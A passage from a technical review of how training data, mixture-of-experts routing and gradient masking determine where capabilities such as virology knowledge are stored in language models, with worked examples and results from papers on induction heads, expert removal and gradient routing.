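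But the heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the researchers had removed the influential samples or duplicated them. Induction heads even kept developing while the model trained on a random 5% of its usual samples. The influential samples affected how quickly the heads formed, but the rest of the data were enough to produce them. This is discouraging for a developer who hopes to prevent a capability by deleting the documents that teach it best, although it should be easier to remove enough data to prevent a model from learning virology than a skill that ordinary text teaches everywhere.

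Chen and colleagues also made artificial training data. They gave a larger language model the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model, had it describe their patterns, and then had it write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% at the end of the test period in all four sizes of model. In the largest, it worked better than text based on that model's own influential samples, which raised the score by less than 3%. So a developer may be able to use a very small model to find which data encourage a circuit, then use those data to train a bigger one, at least up to 160 million parameters, the largest size they retrained.

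Choosing data this way does not control which heads become induction heads. The samples that most influenced one induction head also influenced the others, about ten times as much as they influenced heads of other kinds. Chen and colleagues knew which heads to study only because they reused Pythia's original seeds and data order. With a new seed, the same LaTeX and XML should still encourage induction heads to form, but different heads could take that role.

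### Changing the order of the data

A faster start might not matter if the ordinary run soon catches up. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the technology company Tencent tested this with a much longer run. They used influence scores to choose 1.2 billion tokens of text that encourage the induction circuit, and put them at the start of training for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The rest of training followed the usual schedule, and the run as a whole used the same text as an ordinary one.

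Both runs lasted 100 billion tokens. The model with the special start reached the ordinary model's final validation result after 82 billion, and it was still ahead at the end on every type of text tested. That is a large benefit from a start that made up only 1.2% of the training. In a shorter comparison, to 3 billion tokens, the reordered data also did better in all three independent runs.

The circuit's previous-token step became usable early under both schedules, while the matching step came sooner with the special start. Documents chosen for their influence while the circuit was forming worked better than documents chosen for their influence on the finished circuit. Models of 160 million parameters did better overall, and on maths and code, when training started with text that exercised the steps together and then concentrated on matching than when it mixed the two kinds of text or reversed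 the order.

The new order did not help with general web text, and a follow-up test suggests why. The models answered questions about facts from the web much better when given the relevant passage than when the passage was blanked out or shuffled. They could find facts in the text but often had not stored them. Most of virology is factual knowledge, so a schedule that speeds up the formation of a copying circuit may do little to help a model learn it.

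A model that has stored a fact will not always use it. The Tencent team collected 512 facts that their model could supply when asked directly but tended to get wrong in the middle of ordinary text. After further training, they had it choose between answers in a wording it had not trained on. Training on unrelated control facts gave 82% accuracy, more training on stating the 512 facts gave 84%, and training on using them in a different piece of ordinary text gave 93%.

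The schedule did not determine which heads formed the circuit either. The highest-ranked heads changed while the circuit was forming, and the researchers conclude that the set of steps is stable, rather than any particular head.

### Memorising or working it out

The training mix can also determine which of two circuits a model uses for the same task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each next symbol based on the current one. They drew a fixed set of tables at random before training, and varied the size of the set.

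A model can predict these sequences in two ways. It can memorise all the tables, work out which one produced the current sequence, and use that table's probabilities. Or it can count what has followed the current symbol so far in the sequence, which a version of the induction head does. Memorising needs fewer symbols to make a good prediction, but it fails on tables that were not in the training data, whereas counting works on any table.

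The models memorised when there were few tables and learned to count when there were many. The counting circuit took the same amount of training to appear however many tables there were. With an intermediate number, the models learned to count first and later switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race, in which the circuit that forms faster takes over. The upper threshold seems to be a capacity limit, because a model with too many tables cannot store and retrieve them reliably. Just below this limit, counting lasts long before memorising replaces it. Its duration grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the limit, so halving that distance makes counting last about four times as long.

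In both circuits, the first attention layer attends to the previous symbol. When the model counts, the second attention layer attends mostly to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. When it memorises, the second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence to identify the table, and the circuit also needs the MLPs in both layers. The diversity of the training data changed which kinds of component the task depended on, but not which unit of each kind. This very small model is probably the best example so far of a training mix affecting where a capability is located in a transformer.

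Musat and colleagues describe the competition mathematically in their two-layer model. Suppose most texts follow "Alan" with "Turing". A model that has memorised this pair predicts it well without looking back, so the loss on it is close to zero and there is hardly any gradient left to build an induction head. The induction head still gets a useful gradient from rare words, which the model can't memorise, and from texts about some other Alan. If *r* is the share of predictions that follow a rare word, and *v* is the share of the remaining predictions where the usual answer is wrong, memorising reduces the gradient for the induction circuit to a fraction

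r + (1 − r)v

of what it would otherwise be. With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the circuit gets 28% of the gradient and should take longer to form. Repetition within a text works in the opposite direction. If the relevant pair appears three times in a long passage instead of once, the gradient is about three times as large.

A developer could use this to favour one type of solution, choosing text full of new names and changing associations to encourage looking back at earlier text, or a fixed set of associations to encourage memory. Real language contains plenty of both kinds of data, and large models use both solutions.

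### Whether the location repeats

Researchers have also trained models repeatedly on the same data to see how much the location varies. In the largest of these experiments, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, 2026) trained each of their two-, four- and eight-layer designs 50 times with different seeds, and a 12-layer design five times. Because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, they compared each head with every head in the same layer of another run and kept the best match. They scored how similar the heads' attention patterns were on 100 prompts, with 1 meaning identical.

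In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones. When the researchers let a head match a head in any layer of the other model, most of the best matches were still at a similar depth, but middle-layer heads matched neighbouring layers more often.

A score of 0.70 is an average similarity, not the percentage of heads that reappeared. It depends partly on how distinctive the heads are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble one another, which makes a close match easier to find, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. They also measured all attention heads, not just induction heads. Two heads with similar attention patterns could still pass on different information.

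This uncertainty about the middle layers is a problem because Han and colleagues found the most important neurons for reasoning in the middle-to-late layers of large models. Bali and colleagues report that in later layers, less stable heads tend to matter more for the model's performance, although the correlations are weak.

Training with AdamW, a common method that includes weight decay, made heads more repeatable between runs in the deeper models and barely affected performance. The running total of the layers' outputs, which later layers take as input, was much more similar between runs than the heads were, so different sets of heads can evidently produce much the same information at a given depth.

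### How seeds decide between circuits

A particular circuit can form at different depths in different training runs, even if the average depth is similar. Musat and colleagues used a model with three layers and one head per layer, so an induction circuit could use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They followed training from 12 seeds, and separately mapped which circuit formed as they varied two of the starting weights. All three circuits appeared, even though the task and architecture stayed the same. For some starting weights, a small change altered which circuit formed.

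The circuit with the largest starting weights does not always form, so a developer cannot predict the result just by checking which circuit has them before training. Having the largest starting weights roughly predicted whether the circuit in layers 2 and 3 formed. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large starting weight that it did not use, and the one in layers 1 and 2 seemed to depend on a large weight belonging to a rival circuit. Musat and colleagues suggest that this weight strengthens the rival, which then holds back a third circuit. If three heads can interact in such complicated ways, predicting the result for hundreds of heads from their starting weights looks hopeless for now.

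The same problem appears in Xu's six small language models, which learned to retrieve a secret code. In five of them, the heads that Xu identified were all in the last three of the eight layers, while the sixth relied on four heads in its first layer. In at least one of the five, however, switching off the first-layer heads did about as much damage as switching off the late ones, so the models do not divide completely into early and late. A developer who had studied those five models and reserved the last three layers for the task would have been wrong about the sixth.

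The strongest previous-token head is also in different layers in different models. Xu found it in the fourth of 12 layers in one Pythia model, the sixth of 24 in a larger one, and the seventh of 12 in a GPT-2-style model. These models differed in training data and design, so the seed is not the only possible reason.

### Whether a circuit stays where it formed

Once a circuit has formed, its location is easier to predict. Xu studied a 124-million-parameter model that was trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and then on OpenWebText, another such collection. The same five heads, and no others, passed the test for induction heads before and after the change. They were in the eighth and ninth of the model's 12 layers. This was an easy test of whether the location is stable, because both collections are English web text and the second phase covered only about half a billion tokens. Switching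 to code or another language might have had more effect.

Individual heads do change function over much longer training. Tigges and colleagues followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens and found that some heads became weaker at their original function while the model stayed just as good at the task. When the task was to end a sentence with the right person's name, the heads involved changed but the overall method stayed the same. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, though some substantial changes occurred even late in training. A list of heads that is accurate early in training may therefore be out of date by the time the developer wants to switch them off.

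A developer can use the data to predict whether induction heads will form, and the training settings to predict roughly when. Their depth is harder to predict. The circuit's structure rules out some arrangements and most heads reappear at a similar depth, but training with a new seed can still move a circuit to another part of the network. No method here lets a developer predict, before training starts, which specific heads will become induction heads.

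A developer could wait for the circuit to form and then look for it. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found that induction and previous-token circuits had formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training, which leaves almost the whole run to make use of their location. Virology knowledge probably builds up gradually over the run, so a developer may not be able to find it early.

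## Dividing the data among experts

A mixture-of-experts model seems to offer more control than an ordinary transformer over where it stores capabilities, because its router picks which parts of each layer, called experts, process each token. If virology text always went through the same few experts and other text did not, those experts would be the obvious place to look for the virology capability. A developer can let the router divide the data, assign each subject to an expert in advance, or require only that each document use a small group of experts.

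### How the router works

In an ordinary transformer layer, every token goes through the same MLP. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller MLPs instead, called experts, and the router picks a few of them for each token. The router is a grid of weights with one row per expert. It multiplies each row by the token's hidden state, which is the list of numbers the layer receives for that token. This gives each expert a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *pᵢ* is the probability for expert *i*, and *Eᵢ(x)* is that expert's output for the hidden state *x*, the layer's output is

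y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x),

where the sum covers only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities.

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If *k* is 2, the output is 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x), and the other two experts are not run. Some models rescale the two weights to add up to 1. In the 1991 system of Jacobs, Jordan and Barto, the gate weighted every expert's output. Skipping most experts lets a model with 14 billion parameters use only 1 billion of them on each token, which saves a great deal of computation. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

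As in the 1991 system, small early advantages grow, so a few experts may eventually do nearly everything. Developers prevent this with load balancing, an extra term in the loss. For *N* experts, let *fᵢ* be the share of tokens that go to expert *i* and *Pᵢ* the average probability the router gives it. The term is

N(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

which equals 1 when the model uses all experts equally and rises when it relies on a few.

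The experts in a layer normally have the same design, so by the swap argument virology is as likely to end up in expert 7 as in expert 90. A developer who lets the router divide the data must therefore search for the virology experts after training, and there may not be any.

### What ordinary experts specialise in

Much of the evidence suggests that ordinary experts divide text by kind of word. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and grouped them by which experts a standard model's router favoured. The groups included prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of the verb "to be". Tokens from a single document fell into many groups. If experts divided text only this way, a model would have no virology experts, only experts for the kinds of word that virology papers share with other texts.

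Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the text where each was most active, and then tested the descriptions on new text. They concluded that the typical expert does a narrow task, broader than handling one word but narrower than covering a whole subject. An expert might close brackets in LaTeX, for example, rather than handle LaTeX as a whole. They also found that one neuron in an expert was often enough to detect a concept that an ordinary model spreads over many neurons. This was clearest in models that use a small fraction of their experts on each token, so the design may reduce superposition.

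Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from the hidden states rather than the router. They prove a limit on how much the router's scores for two tokens can differ. The limit is the distance between the two hidden states, measured along the directions in which hidden states vary most, multiplied by how strongly the router responds to those directions, plus a remainder that is usually small. Two tokens with similar hidden states must therefore get similar scores and go to similar experts. Tokens with different hidden states may go to different experts or the same ones. Measurements in five models fit this pattern.

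On this account, virology gets its own experts only if earlier layers give virology tokens hidden states that are similar to one another and different from those of other tokens. A developer would still need to produce those hidden states by choosing training data, and nobody knows how to do that.

Wang and colleagues also tested how closely the choice of experts follows the content of a text. They took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition maths questions, and listed the experts that handled 80% of the tokens in each solution. For two solutions to the same question by different models, the lists overlapped by about 60% (shared experts divided by all the experts on either list). This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different questions, and well below the overlap between one model's repeated attempts at the same question. So the choice of experts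 depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which question it answered. But every text in this test was maths, so the result doesn't show that maths and virology use the same experts. In a separate comparison of maths pages with general web text, two texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than two from the same collection, which would tend to send maths and general text to different experts.

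They also found that gpt-oss-20b used the same experts in its later layers to read an exam question as to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon. It used different experts only once it began to answer the question. When the researchers kept just 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss on answers rose substantially. A developer who looked for virology experts by running only the questions through this model, without letting it answer, could easily pick the wrong ones.

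In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both text and images. The hidden states of text tokens clustered by part of speech more than by subject, while those of image patches clustered by subject, such as medical scans or satellite photographs. To search for experts without any example data, they translated each expert's row of router weights into the words it most resembled, and labelled an expert medical if at least nine of its top ten words were medical. This identified 23 medical experts in one layer, and medical datasets activated them more than other datasets did.

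### Subjects within experts

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) helps to explain why researchers disagree about specialisation. The team scored each neuron inside the experts of six models by how much it added to its layer's output, taking into account the weight the router gave its expert. They did this for nine kinds of text, covering chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code, and kept the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind.

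Two separate samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for different kinds. Random selections would share about 6%. Differences in vocabulary explain only part of the gap between same-kind and different-kind overlap. When the researchers scored neurons only on the distinct tokens that appeared in every sample (6 to 11, depending on the model), the gap was still 74% to 91% of its original size. The models must therefore use partly different neurons for the same word in a medical text and in a program.

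The neurons for a subject are spread unevenly over experts that also serve other subjects. On average, 13% to 23% of a layer's experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons selected for one subject and no other. The router also sent those experts more text from that subject than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. So a router can send more medical text to certain experts even when the model has no medical expert that a developer could delete.

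These neurons also change during training. In OLMoE, an open model with many saved copies, the ranking of experts by importance barely changed from one copy to the next, but the ranking of neurons inside them kept changing. The neuron rankings in the first and last copies from its main pre-training run had a correlation of only 0.34. As with attention heads, a list of virology neurons made early in training would soon be out of date.

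### How the balancing batch affects specialisation

Load balancing can prevent subjects from separating among experts, depending on which texts it covers. Large training runs divide each batch among many processors. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that most open training programs calculated the balancing term separately for the few passages on each processor, which often come from a single subject, and then averaged the results.

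Suppose there are two experts, and each token goes to one of them. One processor has only code and the other has only novels. The router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the novels to expert 2, each with a probability of 0.9. On the first processor, the balancing term is

2(1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1) = 1.8.

It is also 1.8 on the second, so training pushes the router to spread both code and novels over both experts. If the program instead calculates the term over the two processors together, each expert gets half the tokens and an average probability of 0.5. The term is then

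2(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1,

the value for perfectly even use, and the router is free to keep code and novels apart.

Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods in models of up to 43 billion parameters. With the usual method, the models used experts about equally on every subject, and no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on maths or code. When balancing covered the whole batch, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on maths. The models also performed better. For example, a 15-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school maths problems rose from 48% to 54%.

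The wider calculation covers more tokens as well as more varied ones. To separate these effects, Qiu and colleagues drew a random sample from the whole batch, the size of one processor's share. Performance was almost as good as with the full batch, so variety accounts for the improvement. They measured performance in this test, not specialisation, but there is a theoretical reason to expect variety to affect both. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified model, that load balancing makes the router insensitive to whatever all the hidden states in a batch have in common. In a batch of only code, the hidden states share the features that mark them as code, and a router would need those features to send code to dedicated experts.

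Here the training mix clearly affects localisation, since the only change is which passages the program groups together when it calculates one term. A developer who wants subjects to separate should therefore balance over batches that contain many subjects. This still doesn't control which experts process virology, or whether virology separates from cell biology.

### Assigning each subject to an expert

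The most direct way to choose a location is to assign data to experts without using a router. In DEMix, a design Gururangan and colleagues published in 2021, each layer has one expert per domain, such as medical papers or legal documents. During training, each document's domain label determines which expert processes it, so the developer knows in advance which expert will receive the medical papers.

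In the DEMix experiments, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, deleting a domain's expert made the model worse at predicting text from that domain, in most cases nearly as bad as a model that had never trained on it. This test did not measure how quickly the model could relearn the domain, so the capability might still return quickly with further training. The design does not completely confine a domain to its expert, because text from every domain also updates the attention layers, which all the experts share.

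A domain's expert may be of little use by itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* includes samples from a version of DEMix with a core expert for general text and an auxiliary expert for a separate capability. The model continues a children's story in complete sentences when only the core expert is running, but produces fragments when only the auxiliary expert is.

Branch-Train-MiX, from 2024, makes the experts easier to train because they can be trained at the same time on separate computers. The developer copies a trained model several times and trains each copy on a different subject, such as maths or code. The developer then places the copies' MLPs side by side as experts, averages the other weights, and trains the combined model with a router. This final stage weakens the control over location, because the router chooses experts token by token and can send maths text to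 the code expert.

FlexOlmo, from 2025, avoids that joint stage so that organisations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert on its own data alongside a fixed public model, and the developer combines the experts without training them together. An operator can later exclude an organisation's data by leaving out the expert trained on it. Adding the experts improved the public model's performance by a relative 41% on average across 31 tasks.

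These designs give a developer the most control over where capabilities are stored, but they need a label for every document, or at least a separate dataset for each subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min object that fixed divisions limit the model's overall performance, that the labels build in human biases, and that they are often hard to obtain for a whole pre-training corpus and often ambiguous. For example, a paper on how a coronavirus enters lung cells could reasonably go to virology, cell biology or medicine. The developer also has to choose the subjects before training, and may discover only later that a different subject needs to be removable.

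### Keeping each document to a group of experts

EMO, a model by Wang, Bhagia and Min, is a compromise that needs no subject labels but relies on a document usually being about one subject. During training, each document can use only a limited pool of experts.

A toy model with four experts, A to D, shows how this works. Each token uses one expert, and the pool for this document has two places. The document is "the virus replicates", and the router gives these probabilities:

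| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| virus | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| replicates | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

1. The program averages each expert's probability over the document. A and B have the highest averages, so they form the pool.
2. It sets the probabilities for C and D to zero and rescales the others. For "the", A's probability becomes 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 and B's becomes 0.33.
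3. Each token goes to its most probable expert in the pool, so "the" and "virus" go to A and "replicates" goes to B.
4. The model makes its predictions, and training updates the experts it used.

In a standard model, "the" would have gone to D, which might process that word in every document. Here it goes to an expert that is also learning about viruses. Over many documents, this favours experts that specialise in a kind of text rather than a kind of word.

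Load balancing could undo this by spreading each document's tokens across all the experts. The researchers therefore balance over many documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues recommend, so that different documents use different experts. They also pick a random pool size for each document. In a smaller test, a model that always trained with pools of 32 scored 37% on the general-knowledge test MMLU with its best 32 experts, but only 34% with all of them.

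The full-size EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion on each token. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one shared expert, and each token uses eight. The researchers trained it on 1 trillion tokens and compared it with a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%) and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests.

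The difference appeared when they removed experts. For each subject in MMLU, such as biology or history, they used a few example questions to find the most relevant experts and discarded the rest. With a quarter of the experts kept, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point on average, and the standard model's fell by about 10. With an eighth kept, the drops were about 3 and 15 points. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so a 10-point loss removes more than half of the standard model's lead over guessing. In EMO, one example question, shown with a few solved ones, was enough to choose a good set of experts.

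When the researchers grouped tokens by expert use, as they had for the standard model, EMO's groups had themes such as health and medicine, or US politics and elections. The separation was clearer in later layers than in early ones. Introducing the pool rule late in training also produced part of the effect. The researchers took a standard model already trained on 1 trillion tokens and applied the rule for only the last 50 billion. With a quarter of its experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO.

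EMO shows that a developer can use document boundaries, which are part of the data, to separate subjects without labelling them. But the resulting groups are broad, and keeping each document in one pool does nothing to separate subjects that appear in the same documents, such as virology and cell biology. The router still determines which experts form a group, so the developer has to look for the biology experts after training.

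### Removing a group of experts

EMO's main tests show that a group of experts is sufficient for a subject, but a developer who wants to remove virology needs a group that is necessary for it. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups for risky biomedical knowledge as a future use. Their results don't show whether that would work, because the experts they discarded might also have been able to answer biology questions.

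In standard models, removing experts often has little effect. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a test on OLMoE, which uses eight experts per token in each layer. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight from one layer raised the loss by less than 0.09 on average. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.16 and removing seven raised it by 0.43. Most individual layers are so redundant that removing almost any set of experts from one looks harmless, even if those experts matter for virology.

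In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran a stricter test on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. Before switching anything off, they chose, for each of six subjects or languages, the 16 of 128 experts that processed a disproportionate share of its text. To count as a module, a group had to have a larger effect than random groups of 16, and at least three times as large an effect on its own text as on related text. The table shows how much the loss rose.

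| Group switched off | Own text | Upper range for random groups | Most affected related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and maths met the standard on these figures, but only Arabic still met it after the researchers allowed for sampling error. The maths result also depended on the measure. When they measured solved problems instead of loss, switching off the maths group lowered the maths score by 16 points and a general reasoning score by 11, on tests of only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates because it has its own script and vocabulary, while maths, code and general reasoning share computations. Virology papers in English share their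 script and most of their vocabulary with other science, so the Arabic result is not very encouraging for the developer's plan.

Removing selected neurons does far more damage than removing random ones. Zhou and colleagues switched off the top 10% of neurons for each kind of text. Without the code neurons, all six models scored close to zero on two programming tests, whereas removing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points. However, they tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the removed neurons, so the damage may not have been specific to code. The format of the text also mattered. In one model, removing the neurons for Chinese multiple-choice questions cut the score on a Chinese exam from 84% to 37%, while removing those for ordinary Chinese text cut it only to 77%. The exam is multiple-choice, so the first removal may have lowered the score partly by damaging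 the model's ability to handle that format.

The best evidence from recent models that removing experts can remove a dangerous capability comes from REX. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start with a finished model and add eight experts to each layer. Each new expert is a copy of an existing one that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They then continue training on labelled data, updating only the new experts and the router on hazardous text and leaving the new experts out when the model processes general text. As in DEMix, the developer rather than the router chooses where hazardous material is stored, but REX works on a model that has already learned the material.

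In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 79% to 64%. Removing the same number of original experts at random left it at 79%, and the two removals had the same effect on MMLU. The new experts therefore held some of the hazardous knowledge, but 64% is still far above chance, so much of it remained elsewhere in the network.

Jin and colleagues therefore applied a post-hoc unlearning method to the remaining weights, which lowered the score to 30%. Putting the new experts back raised it to 62%. The same procedure gave a cleaner result in Qwen3.5, which scored 81% with the new experts and 32% without them. Its MMLU score was 80% with them and 77% without. Compared with the original models, the versions without the new experts lost the most on neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU but accounted for 57% to 75% of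 the decline.

The result also survived further training better than unlearning alone did. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 43% with the new experts removed, while a version that had only gone through unlearning rose from 44% to 78%. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers fine-tuned the REX model with the new experts still in place and removed them afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous material from the fine-tuning data. This is useful for a developer who wants to keep improving a model before release, but someone who downloads the reduced model would fine-tune it without those experts and might recover more of the knowledge.

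## Restricting which parameters each example can change

DEMix and REX keep a subject in its own experts. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method that gives a developer similar control in an ordinary transformer, which has no experts. Unlike in DEMix, the whole network still processes every text, so the neurons reserved for virology work with the others on each prediction but learn separately.

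### How a mask changes one update

Training programs calculate gradients by backpropagation. They run an example forward through the network, then work backwards from the loss, layer by layer, calculating how the loss depends on each number along the way.

Suppose a tiny network receives the number 1. An early weight, *a* = 2, turns this into *x* = 2, which goes to two neurons. Neuron 1 is ordinary, with incoming weight *w₁* = 1 and outgoing weight *u₁* = 1. Neuron 2 is reserved for virology, with *w₂* = 0.5 and *u₂* = 1. The neurons' activities are 2 and 1, so the output is 3. Suppose also that this is a virology example whose correct output is 5. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to the output is 3 − 5 = −2.

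The gradient for *w₁* is then −2 × *u₁* × *x* = −4. With a learning rate of 0.01, training raises *w₁* from 1 to 1.04, so the virology text has changed an ordinary neuron's weight. To prevent this, the developer applies a mask that sets the derivative at neuron 1's output to zero before the program works further back.

| Weight | Before | After an ordinary update | After a masked update |
|---|---|---|---|
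| *a* (early layer) | 2 | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| *w₁* (into neuron 1) | 1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| *u₁* (out of neuron 1) | 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| *w₂* (into neuron 2) | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| *u₂* (out of neuron 2) | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The mask keeps *w₁* unchanged, but the outgoing weight *u₁* still changes, because its gradient depends on the output error and neuron 1's activity, and the mask affects neither. The mask also makes *a* move only a third as far as it should, because the computed gradient no longer includes the effect that *a* has through neuron 1.

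The general rule covers any network. Let *D(v)* be the routed derivative of the loss with respect to some number *v* in the network, and let the sum run over every number *u* that the network calculates directly from *v*. Then

D(v) = Σ αᵥᵤ · D(u) · ∂u/∂v,

starting from a value of 1 at the loss itself. The developer chooses the mask weights α for each example and each link. If they all equal 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. In the example, the derivative at *x* is normally (−2 × 1) + (−2 × 0.5) = −3, and the mask removes the first term, which leaves −1. A mask weight of 0.5 would halve the learning through a link, and a negative one would reverse it, so that training made that part of the network worse at the example.

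In practice this takes about one line of code per layer. Machine-learning libraries include a stop-gradient operation, which leaves a number unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. If *h* is a neuron's output and *m* is its mask weight, the developer replaces *h* with

m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h).

This always equals *h*, so the network's predictions stay the same, but only the first term passes gradient back. The added computation is negligible next to the network's matrix multiplications.

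### Splitting a code between two sets of digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. The inputs were images of handwritten digits, and the code had 32 numbers. They wanted one half of the code to represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9, so they let each image's gradient flow back only through the half meant for its digit.

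To check the result, they trained extra decoders, which they call certificates, to reconstruct all ten digits from one half of the code, without changing the code itself. If a certificate can't reconstruct a 3 from the half meant for 5 to 9, that half probably contains little information about 3s. This test is stricter than ablation because it can detect information that the original network doesn't use.

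The table gives the certificate's average error per pixel when it reads only the half meant for 5 to 9.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, on images of 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One penalty, on images of 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing, the certificate drew nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. But routing without either of the two penalties did not produce the split. One penalty pushes the numbers in the code towards zero, and the other discourages correlations between the two halves.

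As with faces in AlexNet, filtering the data was not enough by itself. Without a penalty, an autoencoder trained only on the digits 5 to 9 produced a code that worked just as well for 0 to 4, presumably because all digits are made of similar strokes. Cloud and colleagues call the separation they wanted "unnatural" for this task, which is why it needed heavy penalties. They got a similar split in a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, but its accuracy fell considerably, and a quick check suggested that the routing caused the drop, not the penalty.

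### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate to remove a capability from a language model. They trained the model, which had 28 million parameters and eight layers, on simple children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total.

1. Expand: add 64 neurons with random weights to the MLP in each of the first five layers.
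2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the stories. On tokens typical of the forget stories, let the new neurons learn normally but reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune the model very briefly on 64 retain stories to repair some of the damage. Two steps or fewer were usually enough.

The strength of the mask depends on how much more common a token is in the forget stories. The word "tree" appears about 100 times per 10,000 tokens in those stories and never in the others, so the original neurons get a mask weight of −0.75. The word "bird" appears 73 times per 10,000 tokens in the forget stories and 19 times in the rest. Its mask is a blend of 58.5% ordinary learning and 41.5% full routing, which gives the original neurons a weight of

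0.585 × 1 + 0.415 × (−0.75) ≈ 0.27.

They therefore still learn from "bird", but at about a quarter of the normal rate. A word that is common everywhere, such as "the", gets a weight close to 1.

Deleting the new neurons raised the loss on the forget stories. In a control model that went through the same steps without routing, deleting them made almost no difference, so the routing must have put the capability there.

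Cloud and colleagues compared Expand, Route, Ablate with other methods, including the widely used RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a finished model to push a chosen layer's activity on forget text towards a random target, making it meaningless, while keeping the activity on retain text close to its original values. When every forget story had a label, RMU raised the forget loss more than any other method, but most of the effect disappeared after retraining on 64 forget stories. Data filtering was the most robust to retraining. Expand, Route, Ablate did about as well as RMU after retraining, once they adjusted for the general damage it had caused, and combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. Routing had its clearest advantage when many labels were missing, because of absorption, the tendency of unlabelled data to update the same part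 of the network as related labelled data.

Ablation damaged the model's general abilities too much for a developer to release it, even if it knew little about forests. In a sample story about a kind girl, whose prompt did not mention trees, the ablated model wrote that she saw "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

### Masking weights instead of activities

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) that avoids much of this damage. SGTM reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer, and treats each text in one of three ways depending on its label.

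| Kind of text | Parts that process it | Parts it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget data | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as retain data | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

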